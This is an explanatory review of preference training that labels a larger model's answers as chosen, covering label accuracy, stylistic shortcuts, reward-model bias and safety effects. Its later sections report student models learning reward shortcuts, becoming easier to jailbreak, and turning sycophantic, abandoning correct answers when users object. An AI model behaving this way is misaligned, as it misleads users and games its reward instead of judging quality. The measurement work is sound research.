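Geng and colleagues ran the same control on general quality. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed instead lowered the average to 63.2. The differences are small but in the expected directions, which suggests that the gain came from the labels rather than from a general benefit of DPO. Geng and colleagues did not reverse the labels in the larger Tülu experiment.

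### How often the size label is right

Geng and colleagues checked the labels by having GPT-4o judge their best set of pairs, which labeled Qwen 3B's answers as better than Qwen 1.5B's. GPT-4o agreed with the size label on 80.5% of the pairs. A student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the student trained on the size labels.

Suppose for a moment that GPT-4o is always right. Then P in the formula for pairs is 0.805, and working backwards gives

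(μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²) ≈ 0.86

If the two models' answers are equally spread out, the gap between their averages is 0.86 × √2, or about 1.2 within-source standard deviations. The error rate e is 0.195, and the training signal shrinks by

1 − 2e = 0.61

if the errors have nothing to do with content. The 264,806 pairs would then be worth about 0.61² as many perfectly labelled ones, or 98,500. That is still a large dataset, which may be why correcting a fifth of the labels brought no overall gain.

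GPT-4o is not always right, however. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that its predecessor GPT-4 agreed with human annotators only about 65% of the time. If the judge errs at a rate j, independently of the size label, the agreement rate A satisfies

2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2j)

If the judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the size label's, 80.5% agreement means that the size label is right about 88% of the time. Independent errors by the judge therefore make the size label look worse than it is, while shared errors make it look better. If GPT-4o and the size label both pick the more detailed answer when it is wrong, they will agree on those pairs, and the label's true accuracy could be below 80.5%.

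The student trained on GPT-4o's labels also scored higher on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7), which tests resistance to common misconceptions, but lower on AlpacaEval 2. The authors suspect that GPT-4o's preference for long answers caused the lower score. That student's answers were about 200 characters longer, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

No judge is needed when questions have known answers. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired responses from larger and smaller models, labelled the larger model's response as better, and checked the labels against the correct answers. They used seven pairs of models, three solving school mathematics problems and four answering questions by searching for information. The label could be checked only when exactly one response was correct, which happened in only 18% to 24% of the response pairs. Among these,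 the label was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search questions but only 66% to 67% of the time in mathematics.

With DeepSeek-R1's 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions, 23.6% of the mathematics pairs had exactly one correct answer, and the label was right on 66.3% of those. The factor 1 − 2e is therefore 0.326, and 23.6% × 0.326 gives 7.7 percentage points, the difference between the two models' accuracy on the questions. The larger model had this lead even though the label was wrong on about a third of those pairs.

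Yet this pair raised the average of its student, Qwen3-8B, from 72.5 to 77.2, the largest gain of the seven. The Llama pair on search questions had the most accurate labels, at 89.1%, but raised its student's average by only 0.2 points. Much of what these students learned must have come from something other than the correctness of final answers.

### Why an average gap can be enough

Geng and colleagues proved that such learning can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. The models here are classifiers that multiply each input feature by a weight, add up the results and answer yes or no according to the sign of the total. A model's weights can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature. With the inputs that the theorem assumes, which are spread evenly in all directions, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and that of a perfect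 model:

accuracy = 1 − angle/180°

A model 36° away from the perfect one is right 80% of the time.

Two teachers, one more accurate than the other, label each input. The better teacher's answer is always the chosen one. Where the teachers agree, the chosen and rejected labels cancel out and the student does not change. Where they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's answer, even if it is wrong. Averaged over all inputs, the student's arrow moves in the direction

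u_c − u_r

where u_c and u_r are the arrows of the better and the worse teacher, both scaled to length 1.

Each arrow has a part that points along the perfect model's arrow and a sideways part that represents its errors. α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles between the perfect arrow and the arrows of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, respectively. The movement along the perfect arrow is then α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the better teacher is better on average. Some labels are still wrong, but over many inputs the correct ones outweigh them.

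The sideways movement is the difference between the two teachers' errors. It does the most damage when it points the same way as the student's existing errors and makes them larger. Training at first improves the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so the overlap is usually near zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers to improve the student.

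If the teachers' errors in this example are unrelated, the teachers disagree on about 44% of inputs, and the better teacher is right in only 61% of those disagreements. So 39% of the labels that affect the student are wrong. The student still improves, even though both teachers are worse than it is.

The student improves only slightly, though. If all three models' errors are exactly perpendicular, stopping training at the best moment takes the student from 80% to about 80.2%. Training forever takes it down to 57%, below both teachers, because its arrow ends up parallel to u_c − u_r, which points mostly sideways. The theorem explains why the direction can be right, but not a gain of six points on real benchmarks.

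Marking the larger model's answer as better also assumes that the teachers' errors are independent of the student's. But language models learn from much of the same text and may well share misconceptions. Two models from one family also differ in consistent ways unrelated to quality.

### Where a gap does not help

Geng and colleagues trained a student on each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model from 1 to 5. Students generally did better as the gap between the two models' average scores grew, but gaps above about 0.55 points brought no further gain. The quality of the chosen answers also stopped mattering much once the model that wrote them was about as good as the student. DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones produced a larger gain than SFT on the 72-billion-parameter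 model's answers.

Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than it was before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, while the rejected ones came from the 32-billion model in one dataset and the 14-billion model in the other. Comparing models this close in quality produces many wrong labels, but random errors would only weaken the signal rather than make the student worse. The authors noticed that DPO had made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. They suggest this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers.

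A model that is better overall can also be worse on one kind of prompt. Qwen 2.5 3B is better on average than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but it is easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaking, it averaged 57.6 and the smaller model averaged 71.1. The student trained to prefer the larger model's answers fell from 90.1 to 74.7 on the same tests. Geng and colleagues conjecture that labeling by size marked the worse answers as better here. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the student also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pair, whose larger model was the more resistant one, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data. The researchers suspect that the prompts shared by all these datasets were part of the cause. None of the eleven main benchmarks would have revealed the problem, and none of them tests whether a model flatters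 its users.

Choosing two models from the same family doesn't guarantee that the larger one's answers will be better for training either. Sun and colleagues tested this with ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to search with a simulated search engine. Training a student to prefer the 7-billion-parameter version's answers to the 3-billion version's lowered its score on a set of difficult search questions by 1.3 points. They suspect that the two versions had trained on simulations of different difficulty and so had learned different things. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained on answers from a single pair of models consistently did worse than students trained on judged answers from many models.

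### Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, used size labels on a large scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the recipe, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that answer directly.

For the reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The developers didn't use a judge because judged pairs need answers from a varied pool of models, and few open reasoning models existed. They removed chosen answers that had unsuitable topics or mentioned another developer, but left the rejected answers unfiltered because they thought a bad answer might make a useful contrast.

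A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, so its reputation alone would have made it look like a good model to imitate. The developers guess that SFT lowered the score because the smaller model had already learned from better examples.

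For the models that answer directly, Olmo's developers first tried to update the judged data they had used for Olmo 2. They used better models to write the answers and replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1, but the new data did no better than the old.

| Preference data | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (student before preference training) | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2's judged pairs | 55.5 |
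| Judged pairs from newer models, with a newer judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst-scoring answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Size-labelled pairs only | 57.6 |
| Size-labelled and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues think all the newer models were too good. The rejected answers had improved along with the chosen ones, so there was little contrast between them. Adding weak models and always rejecting the worst answer restored the contrast. Choosing models by reputation had failed because a pair's value depends on the difference between its answers, which can shrink as every model improves.

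Size-labelled pairs need no judging and did as well overall as the best judged pairs, but the two kinds taught different skills. The student trained on size-labelled pairs scored higher on mathematics problems, 79.1 to 72.6, and lower on following precise instructions, 78.6 to 82.3. A student trained on both kinds scored 80.0 on mathematics and 83.0 on instructions. About two thirds of the improvement in the average score over size-labelled pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, which rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

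The developers also had to correct for length. In a fifth of the size-labelled pairs, the larger model's answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the smaller model's, and the imbalance was almost as large in the judged pairs. For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores at first, but the model that gave shorter answers did better after later reinforcement learning.

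Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 size-labelled pairs, while scores on competition mathematics kept rising with more. The developers therefore tuned the size of the dataset. In the logistic regression example, too, training on a useful gap for too long ruins the student model.

### What students learn from the pairs

Geng and colleagues read some of their Qwen pairs and found that the larger model's answers were better in different ways. Sometimes only the larger model got a mathematics or programming problem right. It sometimes gave more detail on factual questions, and on questions with short answers it sometimes showed its reasoning where the smaller model gave just the answer.

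Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tried to separate these differences in reasoning models. They distinguish a *generator-level* gap, between the abilities of two models, from a *sample-level* gap, between two particular answers. These correspond to the source and the instance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student model, Nemotron, only on mathematics problems.

To vary the gap between sources, the researchers kept a 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected answers and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including *step coherence*, which is whether each step followed from the one before. On step coherence, the chosen answers scored 0.96 points higher than the rejected ones when they came from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, and 2.0 points higher when they came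 from the 32-billion-parameter version. As the gap grew, the student's mathematics scores barely changed, but its scores in science and programming, which the training data did not cover, rose steadily.

They then removed the gap between sources by taking both answers from one model, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron, and varied only which answers were correct. The student scored about 71.1% in mathematics before this training. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones raised its score to 73.0%. Preferring incorrect answers to correct ones also raised it, and the least successful combination, in which both answers were incorrect, still raised it to 71.9%.

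Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. This fits the results of Sun and colleagues, whose mathematics student models improved even though about a third of the labels were wrong. But because reversed labels also produced a gain, DPO on almost any reasonable pairs might have helped this student model a little. Geng and colleagues saw the opposite when they reversed their labels, though in a different model and on broader tests.

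Finally, Lee and colleagues looked for the most useful pairs within one source-labelled dataset. From 16,500 pairs produced by the 32-billion and 3-billion-parameter models, they kept the 5,000 with the largest gap for each quality. Students trained on these subsets came within 0.65 points of the 60% that the full set achieved on hard mathematics problems, and step coherence was the most consistent guide to which pairs to keep. They recommend picking two models that are far apart, then inspecting the pairs and keeping those in which the answers are far apart too. Their main comparison was with the full set, though, and 5,000 pairs drawn at random might have done nearly as well.

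## When the training signal is the author's style

A developer who marks all of a larger model's answers as chosen wants the student to learn what makes an answer good. But the labels record only which model wrote each answer, so the student can match them by learning to recognise the larger model's writing. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of these labels. If GPT-4o was right, a student that judged quality perfectly would also disagree with that fifth, while one that could only recognise the larger model's writing would match every label.

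A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label without being what the developer wants the label to measure. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and flattery among the shortcuts that reward models learn. A reward model that relies on flattery does well on other pairs from the same dataset, where flattering answers usually win, and badly on pairs where the better answer contradicts the user. Human and automated judges can create shortcuts, for instance by favouring long answers. Source-level labels create many more, because any habit that is more common in one model than the other predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

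### How well a habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues worked out how strong such a clue is. Suppose the model that wrote the chosen answers uses bullet points in a share p of its answers, and the model that wrote the rejected answers uses them in a share q. Someone who knows only whether each answer has bullet points tries to guess which one was chosen. If only one of the two has them, the guesser picks it, and otherwise tosses a coin.

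Let B be the share of pairs in which both answers have bullet points. Then only the chosen answer has them in a share p − B of pairs, and only the rejected answer has them in a share q − B. The guesser is right in all of the p − B pairs, wrong in all of the q − B pairs, and right in half of the rest:

accuracy = (p − B) + ½ × (1 − (p − B) − (q − B)) = ½ + ½(p − q)

If the smaller model uses bullet points more often, the guesser reverses the rule, so the general formula is ½ + ½|p − q|.

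With p at 80% and q at 30%, the accuracy is 75%. If the two models' choices are independent, only the chosen answer has bullet points in 56% of pairs and only the rejected answer has them in 6%. The coin is right in half of the other 38%, so the total is 56% + 19%. Curci and colleagues assume this independence in their proof, but the result holds without it because B cancels out. The accuracy therefore depends only on the totals, unlike Robinson's individual correlation, which depended on the inner cells of his table.

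Several habits together also identify a model more reliably than one does. Suppose the two models differ in three independent habits, each of which appears in 80% of the first model's answers and 30% of the second's. Someone who compares one answer from each model and attributes the one showing more of these habits to the first model, tossing a coin when they tie, is right about 90% of the time.

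Collecting more pairs does not weaken the clue, because the 75% comes from the two models' habits and is the same in a thousand pairs as in a million. Random labelling errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but more pairs give the student more evidence that bullet points go with the chosen answer.

A stylistic clue can also predict the label when both models use it equally often overall. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its small talk, while the smaller model's rates are reversed. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics and small-talk prompts, each model uses bullet points in 55% of its answers, and the formula gives 50%, no better than chance. But within each subject, bullet points predict the label 75% of the time. Because the student sees the prompt along with the answers, it can learn one rule for mathematics and the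 opposite rule for small talk.

Adding more generators can help even when adding more pairs cannot. With a pool of models, the formula uses the average of p − q over all pairs. If half the pairs come from models with rates of 80% and 30%, and the other half from models with rates of 20% and 60%, the gaps of +50 and −40 points average +5, so bullet points predict the label only 52.5% of the time. This works only if the models vary within each subject, not just across the dataset. It also fails for habits that stronger models generally share. If better models usually write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models the developer adds.

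### Single pairs against a judged pool

To test this, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Many models had written its answers, and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. They repeated this with five pairs. Before preference training, the student averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following and resistance to misconceptions.

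| Preference data | Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer | Change in the student's average |
|---|---|---|
| Judged answers from many models | 55% | +4.80 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.67 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.88 |

The five single-pair datasets lowered the student's score by 0.14 points on average. The researchers also trained six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the judged data and on the pairs from the two smaller Qwen3 models. The judged data improved all six students. The Qwen3 pairs worked less well for all six and made three of them worse.

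These comparisons change both the number of models and the method of labelling, so they don't show by themselves that style caused the results. Length, the most obvious alternative, cannot be the main explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length and one of them gave the worst result in the table. In the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, the chosen answer was longer more than 80% of the time, with a median difference of more than 500 characters, compared with 64 in the judged data. But Curci and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides by the length of each answer, which weakens length as a shortcut.

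Formatting identified an answer's author more reliably. The researchers recorded eleven features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final answer. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers using only these features, with no information about whether any answer was correct. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one. (For a single yes-or-no habit, this equals the accuracy in the formula above.) It was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length and 100% for another pair, which they included as an extreme case. Mathematics may be an unusually easy subject for this test, though, because models have their own conventions for marking a final answer.

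During training, Curci and colleagues also tracked how often the student favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. This figure was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with judged data, yet the benchmark scores did not improve. They take this as a sign that the student was learning the authors' habits. Their argument assumes that the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers was the same in both datasets. But they had replaced all the answers, so the gap may have been larger and more obvious in the single pairs.

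The classifier shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the student used it. Testing this directly would require removing the telltale features and training again. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical because the features vary by subject and nobody can list them all in advance. They added generators instead, which should weaken all of these clues at once.

The researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. They could no longer use size, because it does not track quality across model families. For example, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 outperforms the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. For each prompt, they picked two tiers, drew one model from each, and marked the answer from the higher tier as chosen. The table shows the average change in each student's score on seven benchmarks.

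| Student | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine models in tiers | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Adding generators closed between a third and two fifths of the gap with judged data for the first two students, but none of it for Mistral. The gap may have remained partly because the labels were still assigned entirely by source. Models in the middle tier wrote chosen answers for some prompts and rejected answers for others, so their habits were poor clues to the label. But every pair included at least one model from the top tier, whose answers were always chosen, or the bottom tier, whose answers were always rejected, so a student that could recognise those six models could still match every label.

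The gains may also come from the choice of models rather than their diversity. The nine-model dataset used mostly different models from those in the single pairs, and the researchers had ranked them partly by how well they followed instructions. The students improved most at instruction following. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on that benchmark but lost about 3 points each on school mathematics and programming.

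### Why other students improved

The formula also applies to the data of Geng and colleagues, who used fixed pairs of models too. Their experiment with bold headings had shown how far DPO can magnify a consistent difference in style. Yet their students improved as much as students trained on judged data. One of them, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, rose from 50.0 to 55.0 after training on the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, compared with 54.8 after training on the judged data made for it.

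Several differences between the two studies could account for this, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

Geng and colleagues' benchmarks included AlpacaEval 2, whose judge may reward style. Such a preference would explain little of their Tülu student's improvement, because its score also rose from 61.7 to 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks.

**Scale.** They had about twice as many pairs as the 128,000 that Curci and colleagues used, but that should not weaken a shortcut.

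Most of the students in the newer study were older chat models, already released as finished products. Geng and colleagues got their largest gains from models taken partway through training, and their finished Llama model gained less than a point. But judged data improved all the older chat models, so they could still learn from preference pairs.

Curci and colleagues took their single pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and Geng and colleagues took their pairs from Qwen 2.5 and Llama. Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised the score of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo by only 0.67 points, but the developers of Olmo 3 used the same two models and raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter student by 2.6 points. The Olmo 3 developers had the models reason at length before answering, while Curci and colleagues switched this off, so the same pair of models can produce very different training data.

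In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. These averages don't rule out a length shortcut, because a few very long answers can raise the average even if most of the rejected answers are short. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Learning to avoid this is useful for a student, but Curci and colleagues' students could not learn it from their data because answers that hit the limit had been discarded.

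The generators and their answers seem the most likely explanation, because some habits that identify an author are worth copying. For example, the larger Qwen 2.5 model habitually writes out its reasoning, and a student that imitates this style will probably also get better at mathematics. The formula measures how well a habit predicts the label, whether or not the habit is useful. A student has much less to gain from a pair of models that differ mainly in how they format a final answer.

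### Equal on general tests, worse on safety

A student can also learn the wrong thing without it showing up on ordinary benchmarks. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each with DPO on pairs built in several ways. With 10,000 general prompts, how they built the pairs made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged between 56% and 58% on five tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness with every method.

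They then repeated the training with 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. They tested each student with 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate how harmful the answers were. The next table shows the share of answers that got the worst rating, averaged over the six students.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Answers rated most harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Student's own | 54% |
| A larger open model's | Student's own | 55% |
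| The one people preferred in the original dataset | Student's own | 57% |
| The one people preferred in the original dataset | The one people rejected | 26% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28% |
| Best from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same eleven | 22% |
| Best of the student's own | Worst of the student's own | 14% |

In the first three rows, the label depends only on where the answer came from. In the others, a person or a reward model compared the answers before labelling them, and the students were much safer. The two rows with human-preferred answers are especially informative because they take the chosen answers from the same dataset and differ only in the rejected ones. Replacing the answers that people had rejected with the student's own answers more than doubled the share of very harmful answers.

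Curci and colleagues recommend using more models, while Wang and colleagues found that students were safest when a single model wrote everything. The formula explains both results, though they seem to conflict. Adding models weakens the connection between author and label, and using one model for both answers removes it, because p and q are then equal for every habit. A habit can then predict the label only if the reward model that picks the better answer favours that habit.

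Style may not be the whole explanation. The students had already been through safety training, so some of their own answers to harmful prompts were presumably refusals. Marking these as rejected would be an ordinary labelling error, concentrated on the most important prompts, and it would teach the students to refuse less often whatever the style of the chosen answer.

Separate evidence suggests that the students were using a shortcut. When GPT-4o wrote all the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly when the student wrote both the chosen and rejected answers. A simple classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, but its scores for the student's own chosen and rejected answers overlapped.

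Wang and colleagues compared this ease of separation with safety across all the students and datasets, and found that the safest students came from pairs that were moderately hard to tell apart. Pairs that were very easy or very hard to tell apart gave poor results. The very hard pairs may have done poorly because their answers differed too little in safety to teach the student anything. A developer can run a classifier like this before training, and treat a near-perfect score as a warning without aiming for a score close to chance.

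The researchers tried three ways of removing the clues by hand, starting from a dataset whose students gave very harmful answers to 51% of 100 requests. The rate was 49% after equalising the average length of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after stripping out stray formatting, and 53% after matching the two answers for relevance. Chance alone can shift these figures by several points, so there is no sign that any of the changes helped.

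Ye and colleagues offer a more general method, which penalises a reward model when its scores correlate with features such as length or tone. The method consistently improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it needs a list of the features to penalise. That list may miss much of what distinguishes one model's writing from another's, and student models can even pick up traits from text that shows no visible sign of them.

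### When people compare the examples

Recognising the author can also help when people have examined every example, provided that some authors are usually better than others. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps on benchmarks for reward models that score AI-generated videos. These benchmarks consist of pairs of videos in which people have marked the one they prefer. The paper tested a predictor whose only input is which two generators made the pair. It picks the video from the generator that people preferred more often in other pairs from the same two.

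| Benchmark | Number of generators | Generator names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The names alone predicted the preferred video better than VideoReward did on all three benchmarks, although VideoReward did best of the nine reward models on the researchers' own tests. On VBench-2.0, the names predicted the preferred video better than any of the nine models did.

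The human labels here are sound. Better generators make better videos, and choosing the video by its generator's name matches the human label about as often as the formula for pairs predicts when two sources' averages are one within-source standard deviation apart. But a reward model's score is hard to interpret, because a model that gets 75% on one of these benchmarks may have learned to judge videos or to tell the generators apart.

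To separate the two abilities, Li and colleagues made pairs in which the same generator produced both videos. In one test, they cut a video into six segments and shuffled them. People picked the original in all 45 sampled pairs, but the best reward model picked it only 60.8% of the time. Another reward model, PickScore, chose correctly 89.6% of the time when a smaller generator had made the worse video, but 45.0% of the time when the videos differed only in segment order.

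A reward model can also carry over a generator's reputation from its training data. CogVideo won 44.8% of its comparisons in the data used to train VideoReward. On VBench-2.0, people preferred it in only 28.1% of comparisons, but it won 40.9% by VideoReward's scores. Sora was absent from the training data, and VideoReward rated it well below its human score. VideoReward overrated the two generators it had seen in training and underrated the two it hadn't. With only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

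The same method can produce training data in which authorship doesn't reveal the better video. Li and colleagues trained a reward model without human labels on 160,000 pairs, most of which compared a video with an altered version from the same generator. It scored 3.8 points higher than VideoReward on the VBench-2.0 benchmark but 5.2 points lower on MJ-Bench-Video. In some pairs, the worse video came from a weaker generator. Leaving these pairs out lowered the model's scores by less than two points on each of three benchmarks, so the model had learned mostly from pairs in which both videos came from the same generator.

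### Reward models that favour their relatives

Using a reward model to label answers from a mixed pool weakens the connection between author and label, but the reward model can reintroduce some of it. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this base model influences the reward model's judgments. They collected eight models' answers to 977 prompts and had reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen all rank them. This let them compare the reward models' preferences without knowing which answers were better.

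Each group of reward models ranked the answers of its own base model, or of close relatives, higher than the other groups did, by a small but statistically significant margin. Training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference data, which includes answers by Tülu, ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on other data did. But the preference for the base model remained among reward models with the same training data. If such a reward model labels a mixed pool, its relatives' answers will be labeled as chosen slightly more often than they should be, and their style will again help to predict the label.

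Reward models were also more useful in training when they shared a lineage with the model being trained. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to guide the reinforcement learning of a Tülu model that started with an average score of 54.1. Nine reasonably accurate reward models built on Tülu raised that score to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the reward-model benchmark but raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

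The Llama-based reward models did better than the nine built on Tülu at picking the best of 16 answers that Tülu had already written. It is unclear why this skill did not carry over to training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own base model, instead of using the top-ranked model itself.

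## Traits that no single example shows

A patient reader could find most of the faults described so far, such as a false answer or a formatting habit that identifies the author. Other traits pass from teacher to student through examples that look harmless individually. Testing the models that wrote the data can reveal these traits, but reading the data will not. Blank, Ying and colleagues found such a trait in Olmo 3, whose preference data combined size-labelled and judged pairs (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

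### How often a student gives way

*Sycophantic agreement* here means dropping a correct answer because the user objects to it. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question from MMLU, then challenged its answer with one of eleven messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." None of the messages named a different answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones. To compare models fairly, they used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions met this condition, so the questions are easy.

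The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that answers directly gave way 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. The researchers then trained it separately on parts of the data.

| Training after the first SFT stage | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the judged pairs | 21.1% |
| SFT on all the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO on all the pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on the size-labelled pairs | 38.1% |

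(The paper's text gives 35% for the last row, but its full table gives 38.1%.) Six other training methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers in the size-labelled pairs, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. On the same test, the larger model gave way 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. The student therefore became almost three times as sycophantic as even the larger model. DPO had similarly turned a difference of one bold heading into a difference of dozens.

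The result was similar for a second student, Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model. Training on Tülu 3's original judged pairs had lowered the model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

Olmo was already sycophantic before DPO. When the user's challenge named a specific wrong option, it gave way 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. The training changed how it responded to vaguer challenges. Qwen3 0.6B also gave way 59% of the time when the user named an option, so its rate of 0.6% may reflect a tendency to repeat itself more than resistance to pressure.

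### The ratio between the teachers

To vary the teachers, the researchers had nine models from three families answer the prompts behind the size-labelled pairs. They trained 15 students, each on answers from two models in one family, and compared each student's sycophancy with

ln(s_C/s_R)

where s_C is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the chosen answers and s_R is the rate of the one that wrote the rejected answers. This log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). The table shows the six pairs of teachers that the researchers used in both directions, with each teacher's own rate in brackets.

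| Larger teacher | Smaller teacher | Log-ratio with the larger chosen | Student, larger chosen | Student, smaller chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | +3.1 | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | +2.4 | 28.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | +2.2 | 36.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | +0.6 | 22.2% | 5.1% |
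| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% | 17.9% |

The ratio between how often the chosen and rejected models give in mattered more than the chosen model's rate alone. Llama 3.1 8B gives in far more often than Qwen3 32B, but its student ended up less sycophantic because the small Llama that wrote the rejected answers also gives in often.

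Reversing the labels on the original pair cut the student's rate to 0.6%. It also lowered the student's score on the full MMLU from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice.

In the first four rows, the larger teacher is also the more sycophantic one, so the student could show the same pattern by learning to resemble larger models in general. In the last two rows, the larger teacher is the less sycophantic one, and the results are mixed. With the OLMo 2 models, the student became more sycophantic when the chosen answers came from the more sycophantic teacher. With Qwen3 14B and 4B, it became more sycophantic when they came from the larger teacher, although those two teachers have similar rates of sycophancy. Some of the effect may be obedience, since several of the challenges are also instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately."

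### Why DPO responds to a ratio

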